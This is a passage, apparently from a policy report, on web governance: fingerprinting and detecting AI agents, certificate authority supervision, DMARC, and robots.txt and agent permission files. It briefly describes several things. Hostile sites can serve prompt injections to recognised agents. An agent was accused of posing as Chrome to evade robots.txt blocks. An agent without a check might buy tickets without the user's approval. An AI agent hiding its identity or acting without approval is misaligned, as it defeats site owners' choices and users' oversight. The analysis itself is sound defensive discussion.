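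Both studies relied on automated browsers, which can't log in to accounts and which many sites block. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) compared automated visits with the browsing of 30 volunteers over ten weeks, on 3,000 popular sites. The automated visits missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites the volunteers encountered.

Measuring tools can also distort counts of fingerprinting. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared an automated Chromium browser with two AI agents on matching pages. Under a strict test, the share of pages where fingerprinting was detected was 7–8 percentage points higher for Chromium than for the agents. When the researchers excluded one graphics feature, whose records their tools had apparently corrupted, the share was about 3 points higher for the agents.

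It is also hard to tell why a site fingerprints its visitors, since banks and shops use the technique to catch fraud. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024) describes an experiment that changed a browser's fingerprint and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an advert, and which adverts appeared. The researchers concluded that advertisers use fingerprints for tracking and targeting.

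### What the W3C can change

The W3C can limit fingerprinting when it designs new web features. Doty and Ritter ask designers to consider how much a feature distinguishes one browser from another, whether anyone could notice a site misusing it, and how long the value it reveals stays the same. They also ask whether a site needs the user's permission to read the value, and whether different sites see the same value.

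A page might, for example, want to know the battery level so that it can postpone heavy work when the charge is low. A reading such as 0.81234567 has a huge number of possible values. Rounded to one decimal place, it has eleven, which give at most 3.5 bits of identifying information. A choice between "low", "medium", "high" and "charging" gives at most 2 bits, and a yes-or-no answer to whether the battery is low gives at most 1.

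Browser makers can also remove a feature. Researchers published a privacy analysis of the web's battery interface in 2015, and Mozilla removed websites' access to the interface in Firefox in 2017. Chromium kept it, and *Byte by Byte* lists the battery level among revealing functions. Other changes make browsers look more alike, such as Firefox and Safari showing sites only a standard list of fonts. Doty and Ritter generally prefer this approach to giving random answers, because it hides each person in a larger crowd and is less likely to break pages.

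Yet these measures only reduce the information available to trackers. Doty and Ritter consider it "implausible" that technical means alone could eliminate fingerprinting by a determined company. Sites need to know some device traits to work properly, and new browser features keep exposing others. WebGPU checks each program for memory errors, but a program that passes can still reveal a lot about the graphics chip. Sites have hardly begun to exploit this. Santos-Grueiro checked the 10,000 most popular sites and found 56 cases of WebGPU activity or code as a page loaded, mostly checks of whether the feature was available.

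A technical standard also cannot control what a company does with the answers on its own servers, so a real prohibition has to come from a law or a contract. When the W3C published an earlier version of the guidance in 2019, Craig Spiezle wrote to its mailing list that his one worry was that fingerprinting apparently could not be prevented. He joked that perhaps the web needed a "Do Not Fingerprint" signal. Such a signal would have had the same weakness as Do Not Track, and violations would have been even harder to detect.

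### Google drops its ban

Until 2025, Google's contracts with companies that used its advertising platforms banned device fingerprinting. heise online's *Google* quotes the clause, which began "You must not use device fingerprints". The rule was clear, and Google could suspend the account of a company that broke its policies. On 18 December 2024, Google announced that it would remove the clause on 16 February 2025.

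Google's *Platforms program policies*, the text that replaced it, doesn't mention fingerprinting. It requires companies to disclose the technologies they use to collect data, including "IP addresses, or other identifiers". Companies still need a user's consent before they use Google's products to identify the user or to link anonymous data to personal details.

Google's *Updating our platform policies to reflect innovations in the ads ecosystem* (2024) gives two reasons for lifting the ban on fingerprinting: new privacy technologies let companies use data without re-identifying people, and advertisers need ways to reach viewers and measure results on internet-connected televisions. The second reason may justify using network addresses on televisions, but it doesn't explain why Google also lifted the ban for web browsers, where cookies still worked.

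The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), objected the next day. Its *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting* (2024) called the change "irresponsible" and quoted Google's 2019 view of fingerprinting: "We think this subverts user choice and is wrong." The ICO's main concern was that people would have less control over tracking. Clearing browser data removes cookies, but a company that uses fingerprinting could recognise the person again immediately.

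The practical effect of the change is hard to judge. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* came out while Google's ban was in force, so the ban hadn't ended the practice across the advertising industry. The study doesn't show whether the companies involved were Google's customers. Still, Google could investigate its customers and cut them off, and the change removed its explicit reason for doing so over fingerprinting.

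The UK's rules on cookies cover any technology that stores or reads information on a person's device, including fingerprinting, according to the ICO's *What are storage and access technologies*. The regulator published the final version of this guidance on 29 April 2026. Advertisers currently need consent, but Inside Privacy's *Three notable changes to the UK ICO's guidance on cookies* reports that the ICO plans to advise the government on possible exemptions for "privacy-preserving" advertising.

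Rules on fingerprinting will be harder to enforce than rules on cookies. The ICO's *Final storage and access technologies guidance published* (2026) reports that 99% of the UK's 1,000 most popular websites now meet the regulator's standards for cookie banners. An inspector can check a banner by visiting the site, but would need the company's server records to find passive fingerprinting.

### Recognising agents by their traits

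Websites that want to control agents have good reason to try fingerprinting, because it doesn't require the agent's cooperation. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested how well a site could recognise six agent systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website with seven test pages and sent each agent through it 30 times with the same instructions. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel. Another had a quiz in which hidden labels in the page's code contradicted the visible answers. For comparison, 30 people did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers visited the site 30 times each.

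The researchers recorded four layers of traits:

- the timing of the visitor's requests
- the settings the visitor's software proposes when it opens an encrypted connection
- the descriptive lines, called headers, that come with each request
- mouse movements, key presses and scrolling on the page

They trained a program on 29 of the 30 runs for each type of visitor, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had served as the test.

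| Traits used | Visitors to tell apart | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | Agents, people and crawlers | 85.7% |
| Connection settings | Agents, people and crawlers | 76.7% |
| Headers | Agents, people and crawlers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Agents and people | 100% |
| All four | Agents and people | 100% |

Some agents could be identified before they interacted with the page. For example, 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were easy to recognise as automated, but their connection settings and headers were so similar that the program never correctly identified Gemini from either alone. Their behaviour distinguished them, because each typed text one key at a time with its own pattern of key presses and mouse movements. Skyvern, by contrast, filled in the boxes without pressing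 any keys.

The perfect score needs several qualifications. Kang and colleagues excluded crawlers from it because crawlers don't run the script that records behaviour. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the connection settings that the program classed as "human" may simply have been that laptop's. The agents did the same tasks on the same pages in training and testing, and the researchers didn't try later versions of the agents or agents that deliberately imitated people.

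Thirty people are also too few to rule out frequent mistakes. A program that wrongly flagged 9% of people would still have about a 6% chance of getting all thirty right. Even a much lower error rate matters on a busy site. Suppose a ticket seller gets 10,000 visits, 200 of them from agents, and its program catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 200 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it flagged would be people.

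The seller would also have to decide early. After three requests, the program's score was only a little above 60% on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. Kang and colleagues suggest starting visitors on a page with nothing sensitive, to give the site time to watch. The ticket seller could show its timetable first and decide before checkout.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had already reached a similar result with seven agents and 56 students using their own computers. Browser traits were of limited use when several agents shared the same kind of browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. Their program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. The comparison favours their program, which was trained on the same agents and site, but it still suggests that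 commercial defences miss many agents.

### Identifying agents without identifying people

A site can't look for agents without also examining its human visitors. To tell whether the traveller or an agent is filling in the form, the ticket seller has to record how everyone types and moves the mouse, and these habits can help identify a person. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, in which browsing behaviour removed 78–85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute. A seller that collects this data to block resellers' bots could also use it to recognise customers who haven't logged in, or sell it to ads.example.

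Better privacy protection in browsers could make this worse. As browser makers follow the W3C's advice and make their browsers look alike, sites learn less from screen sizes and fonts. Sites that want to detect agents then have to rely more on behaviour, which browsers can't easily standardise. They may also mistake people who browse in unusual ways for machines. For example, a password manager fills in a box without any key presses, as Skyvern does, and many blind customers never use a mouse.

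The conflict is smaller when the agent runs in the cloud. Thousands of travellers may then use the same type of browser on the same type of server, so the device's traits identify the agent's maker but not the individual traveller. Travellers whose agents work inside their own browsers don't get this protection.

Fingerprinting can also put the traveller at risk. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that agents' fingerprints are more uniform than people's, so a hostile site can recognise an agent and show it a page that no human visitor sees. That page could contain a prompt injection, and the traveller would find nothing wrong if they checked the site themselves.

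Agents could instead identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so that sellers would not have to study every visitor's behaviour to find the honest agents. Resellers' bots would not sign, so sellers will probably keep fingerprinting visitors that have no signature. A rule could allow this for security if sellers deleted the records soon after and did not share them with advertisers. Customers could not check whether a seller had complied, so the rule would need a regulator with the power to inspect sellers' servers.

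## Web certificates and email: rules enforced by dominant companies

Some companies can enforce technical rules without a regulator's help. Browser makers decide which organisations may vouch for a website's identity, and since 2017 Google has stopped trusting several that broke the rules. Google and Yahoo have similar power over bulk email, because a business whose messages they block can't email many of its customers.

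### How a browser checks a certificate

When the traveller opens the ticket seller's site, the browser must check that it has reached the seller and not an impostor on the same Wi-Fi network. It relies on a certificate, a small signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certification authorities, or issuers, sign these files.

1. The seller creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks an issuer for a certificate for tickets.example.
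2. The issuer checks that the seller controls that address, for instance by asking it to put a particular file on the site.
3. The issuer enters a preliminary copy of the certificate in a public log, which returns a signed timestamp.
4. The issuer signs the certificate, and the seller installs it on its server.
5. When the traveller connects, the browser checks the name, the dates, the timestamp and the issuer's signature. The server also has to prove that it holds the private key.

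The browser accepts the signature only if it leads back to an issuer in the root store, a list kept by the browser's maker. Otherwise the traveller sees a full-page warning. A valid certificate shows that the browser has reached tickets.example, but not that the seller is honest.

Any issuer on the list can issue a certificate for any site. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), a measurement study, treats this authority as one of the system's biggest problems. A careless issuer in one country could let an attacker impersonate a bank in another, even if the bank had never dealt with that issuer. Browser makers therefore have good reason to be strict with every issuer.

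### How browser makers supervise issuers

The basic rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers. Its Baseline Requirements include rules on how an issuer must check who controls a site and when it must cancel a faulty certificate within 24 hours. The Forum can't force anyone to comply, but browser makers trust only issuers that follow its rules, and an issuer that Chrome doesn't trust would struggle to sell certificates.

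Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an outside auditor to examine each issuer at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. It also requires issuers to log certificates publicly, so the ticket seller can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. An issuer that breaks a rule must post an explanation on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, even if the breach seems harmless.

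Issuers do report small lapses. From 15 June 2026, Google required each issuer to state in its published policy that it follows Chrome's rules. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, missed the deadline, and a staff member posting as aaron (2026) filed a public incident report.

Several browser makers also pool information in a database they run together, whose policy requires certificate issuers to disclose their details there (CCADB, 2026). Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced that issuers would have to describe their practices in enough detail for a competent outsider to judge them.

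Google also makes rules that the Forum hasn't adopted. One concerns root certificates, the top-level certificates from which all others derive their authority. From September 2027 Chrome will trust at most two roots per issuer. DigiCert, a large issuer, chose 12 November 2026 to start moving its customers' new certificates to the two roots it will keep. Another Google rule allows these roots to be used only for identifying websites, not for other purposes such as signing email. In July 2026 Google reported that the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional had violated this rule. Firmaprofesional decided not to contest the report and accepted that Chrome would reject new certificates from the root concerned after 30 September.

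### Symantec, Entrust and two smaller issuers

Symantec owned several well-known certificate brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public mailing list pointed out some questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations.

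Google first proposed August 2017 as the date to start rejecting Symantec's certificates, and Mozilla suggested late 2017. After hearing from Symantec and others, Google settled on April 2018 for certificates issued before June 2016, and October 2018 for nearly all others from the old system. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a joint effort by browser makers.

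The removal forced many websites that had done nothing wrong to replace certificates that hadn't expired. A site that got its replacement from Symantec's old system had to replace it again before October 2018.

Google had a gentler method by the time it acted against Entrust, another large issuer. Chrome can now reject only the certificates that a public log recorded after a chosen date. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and set the cut-off at the end of 11 November. Certificates logged by then kept working until they expired. Entrust couldn't avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates, because the log supplied the timestamp.

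Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, wrote on Google's behalf that Entrust had repeatedly broken the Baseline Requirements, sometimes deliberately, and had published late or incomplete incident reports. Dickson added that Entrust had been making and breaking similar promises for more than six years. Entrust submitted two reports in its defence, but Google found neither convincing. Dickson called the decision "firm" but left Entrust a way to regain trust later. In early 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

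In 2025, Google also gave Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary two months' notice that Chrome would stop trusting their new certificates (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). The American company's decision affected part of a foreign government, since the certificates included some issued in the name of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet.

### The vote to cut certificates to 47 days

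A certificate records who controlled a site on the day of issue. If a ticket seller gives up its web address and somebody else buys it, the seller's old certificate may remain valid for months. The issuer can cancel it, but browsers don't reliably learn of cancellations. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage because every browser checks the expiry date.

Certificate issuers resisted shorter certificate lifetimes for years because frequent renewals annoy their customers. A proposal to shorten them failed, with 11 issuers in favour, 20 against and two abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Apple imposed a 398-day limit anyway in 2020. Ristić (2025), who writes a newsletter on web encryption, explains that issuers had no choice because Apple was so dominant.

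The next cut in certificate lifetimes, to 47 days, went through the CA/Browser Forum. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed it, and employees of Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed it. To pass, it needed two-thirds of issuers' votes and a majority of browser makers' votes. According to the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted for the proposal in April 2025, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, notes that Google had earlier promoted a 90-day limit but supported Apple's stricter one.

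The maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029, when a site will have to renew about eight times a year. Few people will want to do that by hand, so sites will need software that renews certificates automatically. SSL Insights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap* warns that the 200-day limit already disrupts annual renewal routines and that forgotten certificates will expire unnoticed.

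The lack of opposition is weak evidence that issuers were persuaded. They had voted against shorter lifetimes in 2019, but shorter lifetimes came a year later anyway, so they had little reason to think that another "no" would help. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer, abstained. In its explanation, which Helme reproduces, it supported shorter lifetimes in general but thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, and feared that sites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption.

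### What Google and Yahoo required of bulk senders

Forging the "From" address on an email is easy, so a fraudster can send the traveller a fake refund notice that appears to come from the ticket seller. Three technical measures make this harder:

- With SPF, the seller publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the seller's mail server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature.
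- With DMARC, the receiving server compares the visible "From" address with the results of the other two checks. The seller also publishes a policy for messages that fail: "none" (do nothing), "quarantine" (treat as spam) or "reject".

In October 2023 Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate their email. These bulk senders would also have to let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo adopted similar rules, and enforcement began in February 2024.

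Google can impose these penalties without a court or regulator. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns that unauthenticated mail may bounce or land in the spam folder. A sender with a complaint rate above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed lower for seven days in a row. Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025. A company that reaches the bulk threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

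Google and Yahoo made DMARC a condition for reaching their users before it became a formal standard. The IETF had published it in 2015 only as an informational document, and SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* reports that a revised version has since gained formal status.

### What changed in people's inboxes

Much of the evidence comes from companies with something to gain. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported Google's own figures on unauthenticated mail and a count of new DMARC records from Valimail, which sells email authentication. Red Sift, another vendor, published its own count in *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance*.

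DMARC records are public, so independent researchers can look them up. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day for eight months. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin, who works for an email marketing company, analysed university-run scans of the top million domains rather than the company's own data. The Internet Society published a separate measurement.

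| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, in Dark Reading | Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 2024 | Down 65%, or 265 billion messages |
| Valimail, in Dark Reading | Domains adding DMARC each month, 2023 to late 2024 | From about 55,000 to 110,000 |
| Red Sift | Growth in DMARC use among 72.85 million domains, February to December 2024 | 2.32 million more |
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 domains with a DMARC record, April to December 2025 | From 55.6% to 58.4% |
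| Länge and colleagues | The same domains with "reject" for all failures and with reports switched on | From 13.1% to 14.8% |
| Berezin | Domains in the top million with a DMARC record, July 2026 | 458,467, of which 46.9% enforced a policy |
| Internet Society | Domains with a DMARC record | 58.1%, of which 64.0% enforced a policy |

The independent studies support the claim that the rule spread DMARC records. Berezin's data show a step up in adoption in 2024. But about half the records in Berezin's sample do nothing to stop forged mail, which the vendors' totals don't show. More than 58,000 domains publish the same minimal record, with the policy "none" and no address for reports. Google and Yahoo accept "none", so many senders did only the minimum. The Internet Society found a higher share enforcing a policy, but it used a different sample, and Berezin counted only domains that applied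 their policy to every failing message.

DMARC is also far less common outside the most popular sites. A study described in APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) found it on 15.9 million of 280.3 million active domains.

*The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a stricter rule, a 2017 US government directive that gave federal agencies a year to adopt DMARC and required them to move to a "reject" policy. The share of agencies' domains using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. Agencies have to obey their own government, so the comparison favors the directive, but it suggests that Google and Yahoo could have required more than a bare record.

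Nobody outside Google can check the 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, because only Google sees all the mail that reaches Gmail. The figure is plausible, since unauthenticated mail risks rejection. It doesn't show that people received less fraud, because a fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Gmail users flagged 35% fewer scams than a year before, but credited new Gmail security features, including AI models.

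### Google withdraws a test for genuine devices

In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for a website to check whether a visitor's browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The browser would send a request to an "attester", such as the maker of the operating system, which would examine the device and sign a short statement. The site would check the signature before deciding how to treat the visitor. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots and advertising fraud with less fingerprinting.

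Mozilla opposed the plan, and Brave refused to include it in its browser. Critics feared that sites would turn away people with unusual browsers, modified phones or less common operating systems. A new browser might have needed an attester's approval before its users could use their bank's website. The engineers had considered withholding the statement from a small share of visits so that sites couldn't fully rely on it, but this didn't satisfy the critics. In November 2023 Google dropped the proposal and turned to a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

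The critics were right to treat the device test differently from Google's rules for certificates. A certificate issuer chooses to enter a business in which every browser user depends on its work. The device test would have applied to ordinary people's software, and companies that make operating systems, including Google, would have decided which software passed.

### The EU obliges browsers to accept some certificates

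European legislators objected to leaving decisions about certificates entirely to browser makers. A 2021 proposal to revise eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, required browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which name a site's legal owner and come from issuers that EU national authorities have approved. Supporters wanted people to see who was behind a website and didn't want a few mostly American companies to decide which European issuers could do business.

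Browser makers objected that the law might force them to trust a certificate issuer that failed their own security checks. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) records their argument that the requirement undermined interoperability and privacy, and similar objections from the Internet Society. In a 2023 open letter, hundreds of security researchers warned that a government could use an approved issuer to intercept people's encrypted traffic.

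The law the EU adopted in 2024 is a compromise. It requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity, but preserves browser makers' freedom to secure web connections as they think best. A browser maker with well-founded concerns about a certificate may restrict it, but must then report its reasons to the authorities. If the supervising authority investigates and finds no ground to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the restriction.

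That gives a European issuer a review of the browser maker's decision by a public body, which Entrust never had. But an authority may be slower than a browser maker to recognise a dangerous issuer, or may want to protect a national company. Letting the browser maker act first and face review afterwards is a reasonable way to limit these risks.

### Should companies enforce the web's rules?

Certificates meet all four conditions better than any earlier case. The Forum agrees on the basic text, issuers apply it, public logs and audits expose many breaches, and removal can end an issuer's business. Google blocked new Entrust certificates less than five months after announcing the decision. Under P3P, by contrast, thousands of sites sent invalid privacy policies for years without penalty.

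Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post by someone who works in the field, defends the removals as accountability. Issuers under investigation often say that the rule should change or that their mistake didn't affect security. The post argues that lowering standards for one issuer endangers everyone. This is convincing for certificates because any listed issuer can vouch for any site.

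The main objection is that the company making the decision has its own interests. Google issues certificates through Google Trust Services, so it supervises its competitors. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Google adds and removes root certificates "at its sole discretion" and that the changes reach users' devices automatically. Entrust could argue its case in public, but Google made the final decision about Chrome. The published evidence makes a purely self-serving removal harder to hide, and other browser makers can publicly disagree, but neither gives a certificate issuer a way to appeal.

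Google's rules can also affect activities that have little to do with Chrome. Ristić points out that once Chrome reserves a root for identifying websites, the issuer can't use it for anything else, even outside Chrome. Other uses have to move elsewhere, including client authentication, in which software presents a certificate to prove its identity to a server. A company that wanted to identify its web agents this way would need a separate system of issuers.

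These rules are harder for small organisations to follow. A large ticket seller has staff to automate renewals and configure DMARC, while a village theatre may depend on a volunteer. A theatre that sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day is exempt from the bulk rules, but it still needs a certificate. Email has also become more concentrated. In Berezin's data, Google and Microsoft receive mail for 38.6% of popular domains that accept it, and the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Most of that decade came before the 2024 rules, so the rules can't be the main cause of the decline, but they give small operators another reason to stop running their own servers.

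### Which company could do this for web agents?

Chrome can enforce certificate rules because every issuer needs access to Chrome's users. To have the same power over web agents, a company would need to stand between most agents and most websites and be able to tell which agents break the rules, and no company does both today.

Google controls what agents do in Chrome, but not what they do in other browsers or on rented servers. Google also makes agents, so it would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved ones. Content delivery networks and card networks can block agents from the sites and payments they handle, but each covers only part of what an agent does.

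If the agent works inside the traveller's own browser, the seller could ask the device for a signed statement that a person pressed "buy". The operating system's maker could provide one, but a seller that insisted on it would again turn away customers whose devices the maker didn't approve. Critics feared the same result from Web Environment Integrity.

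## How websites refuse agents: robots.txt, permission files and lawsuits

Website owners can ask a web agent to stay away, block it, or sue its maker. The request usually goes in a text file called robots.txt, a convention from 1994 that nobody has to obey. Newer files list what an agent may click or buy, but they are voluntary too. Amazon sued to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent, and in August 2026 an American appeals court ruled that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. The ruling left Amazon free to enforce its contract with its customers.

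### How robots.txt works

The file sits at a fixed address, such as tickets.example/robots.txt. The ticket seller might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Each `User-agent` line names the crawler that the rules below it apply to, and the asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. A crawler that follows the standard fetches this file first and looks for its own name. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text, finds its name and stays off the whole site. Any other crawler follows the first group, so it may read the timetable but not the checkout pages. It may still read the checkout help page, because the longer of two matching rules applies. If the file doesn't exist, crawlers may read the whole site. If the request for the file returns a server error, they must stay off the whole site.

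Martijn Koster proposed the robots.txt format in 1994, but the IETF didn't publish it as a standard, RFC 9309, until 2022. The RFC covers "automatic clients known as crawlers" and states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file therefore breaches etiquette, but the standard doesn't treat this as unauthorized access.

Search engines mostly complied with robots.txt anyway. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to shared interests, since search engines wanted pages to index and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI crawlers send far fewer visitors. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, OpenAI's 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.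 A site therefore gets little in return for admitting OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawler, and those companies have less to lose if it shuts them out.

### How many bots comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used their university's web logs to study 130 bots that identified themselves by name. Over 40 days, they changed the robots.txt files to see how the bots reacted. The bots complied less when the rules were stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file.

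TollBit, a marketplace where publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that violated a site's robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Most AI bot requests on those sites therefore did not violate robots.txt. TollBit earns money when publishers stop relying on robots.txt, and its customers are mostly publishers, so the trend is more useful than the exact level.

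Both counts depend on recognising the bot. A bot that presents a Chrome user agent doesn't appear in a list of declared bots, so the true rate of non-compliance is probably higher.

Many site owners can't use robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found strong demand for a way to refuse AI crawlers. But many didn't know about robots.txt, and some used hosting services that gave them no control over it.

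### Whether robots.txt binds an agent sent by a user

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all bots and asked Perplexity's service questions about them. The service answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac.

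Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it, and that fetching a page to answer one person's question is different from crawling. Google likewise states in its developer documentation that its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when they act on a user's request. Anthropic, by contrast, has told site owners that they can use the file to stop Claude from fetching their pages for a user.

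The text of RFC 9309 supports Perplexity on the narrow question of whether an agent must check robots.txt before opening a single page for a user. Browsers have never had to check it, and software that opens one page because a reader asked for it does much the same job. The argument gets weaker as the agent does more on its own. If a traveller asks for the cheapest fare in June and the agent opens 300 pages to find it, it puts as much load on the seller's server as a crawler would. Robots.txt can't treat these two requests differently, because it offers only "allow" and "disallow" for each address.

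Disguising an agent as an ordinary browser is harder to defend than ignoring robots.txt. Even if robots.txt doesn't apply to an agent, a site's owner can still decide whom to serve, but can't make that decision about an agent that hides what it is.

### AI Preferences is still unfinished

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, in January 2025 and hoped to finish that August, but the group was still writing in 2026. One draft defines a small vocabulary of uses, such as training AI models, and the other explains how to attach a preference to a page or put it in robots.txt. In the 2025 drafts, a newspaper that refused training would write `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Members have argued over whether a site should be able to keep its pages out of AI answers while staying in ordinary search results.

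This work matters a lot to the newspaper but very little to the ticket seller, who wants to control what the agent does on the site.

### Files that state what an agent may do

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json for this purpose. A site puts it at a standard address and can override it on particular pages. The file has two kinds of rule. Resource rules apply to parts of a page, such as a button, and action guidelines describe behaviour in ordinary English. The ticket seller's file might contain the following:

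```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
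    { "directive": "MUST NOT", "description": "Buy tickets for resale." }
  ]
}
```

An agent may read everything, press the search button ten times an hour, and press "buy" only after a person has confirmed. The buttons are already labeled `#search` and `#buy` in the page's code, so the seller doesn't need to rebuild its pages.

If the traveller's agent follows the file, the software that drives its browser looks up each button there before clicking it. At `#buy`, it stops, shows the traveller the train and the price, and clicks only if the traveller agrees. This check is ordinary program code, so the language model can't override it. But the rule against resale is a sentence that the agent's maker adds to the model's instructions, and the model might not obey it. Marro and colleagues admit that a hostile site could use such sentences for prompt injection, and they advise agent makers to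 treat the whole file as untrusted.

If the agent's maker never installed the check, the agent could search forty times in ten minutes and then buy a ticket without asking the traveller, and the file would not stop it. The seller can count searches on its own server, so it can detect the excess searches and slow the agent down or block it. It probably can't detect the unapproved purchase, because the order looks the same whether or not the traveller approved it.

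Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of their proposal. They argue that small sites couldn't afford to run it, and that a site can concentrate on blocking rule-breakers once honest agents have a way to behave well. They have written a Python library that checks the rules and a tool that generates the file from plain instructions. They "suspect" that many agents would comply but offer no measurements. Their best argument is that if the common toolkits for building agents include the check, developers have to go out of their way to remove it. Do Not Track shows the limit of that argument, since all the major browsers sent the signal and the companies that would have lost money by obeying it ignored it. Compliance may be better with agent rules, because asking for confirmation before a purchase slows the agent but doesn't reduce its maker's income.

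Bandara and colleagues propose a broader policy file, agents.txt, and a set of labels that an agent would send with each request, including one for its purpose, such as personal use, research or training. The site would then choose a suitable limit. An anonymous personal agent could read slowly for free, a subscriber's agent would get what the subscriber had paid for, and a training crawler would need a licence. Sites would block only malicious behaviour. The scheme gives sites more choice than robots.txt does, but it has the same weakness as P3P, because a training crawler can label itself "personal use" even with the signatures the proposal calls for.

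A third effort, the W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026), plans a machine-readable way for sites to govern form-filling, bookings and orders by AI agents. Wolfgang Wimmer proposed the group on 22 March 2026. The W3C launches a community group once it has five supporters, and anyone with a free account can join. Hosting a group doesn't imply W3C endorsement. A2WF has listed no specification so far.

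| File | What it covers | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which pages crawlers may fetch | Nobody, though major search engines do |
| AIPREF | How AI systems may use the text | Nobody, and the text is unfinished |
| agent-permissions.json | What agents may click, how often and with whose approval | Nobody |
| agents.txt | Which agents get in, by purpose | Nobody |

An agent maker that wanted to behave well would now have to support several formats or guess which one will be widely adopted, and the ticket seller has the same problem. The W3C group could help most by combining the existing proposals into one file.

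### Contract, trespass and hacking law

A site can go to court when its requests and blocks have failed. American law matters most here because many of the largest platforms are American, and it gives sites three main legal routes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews all three.

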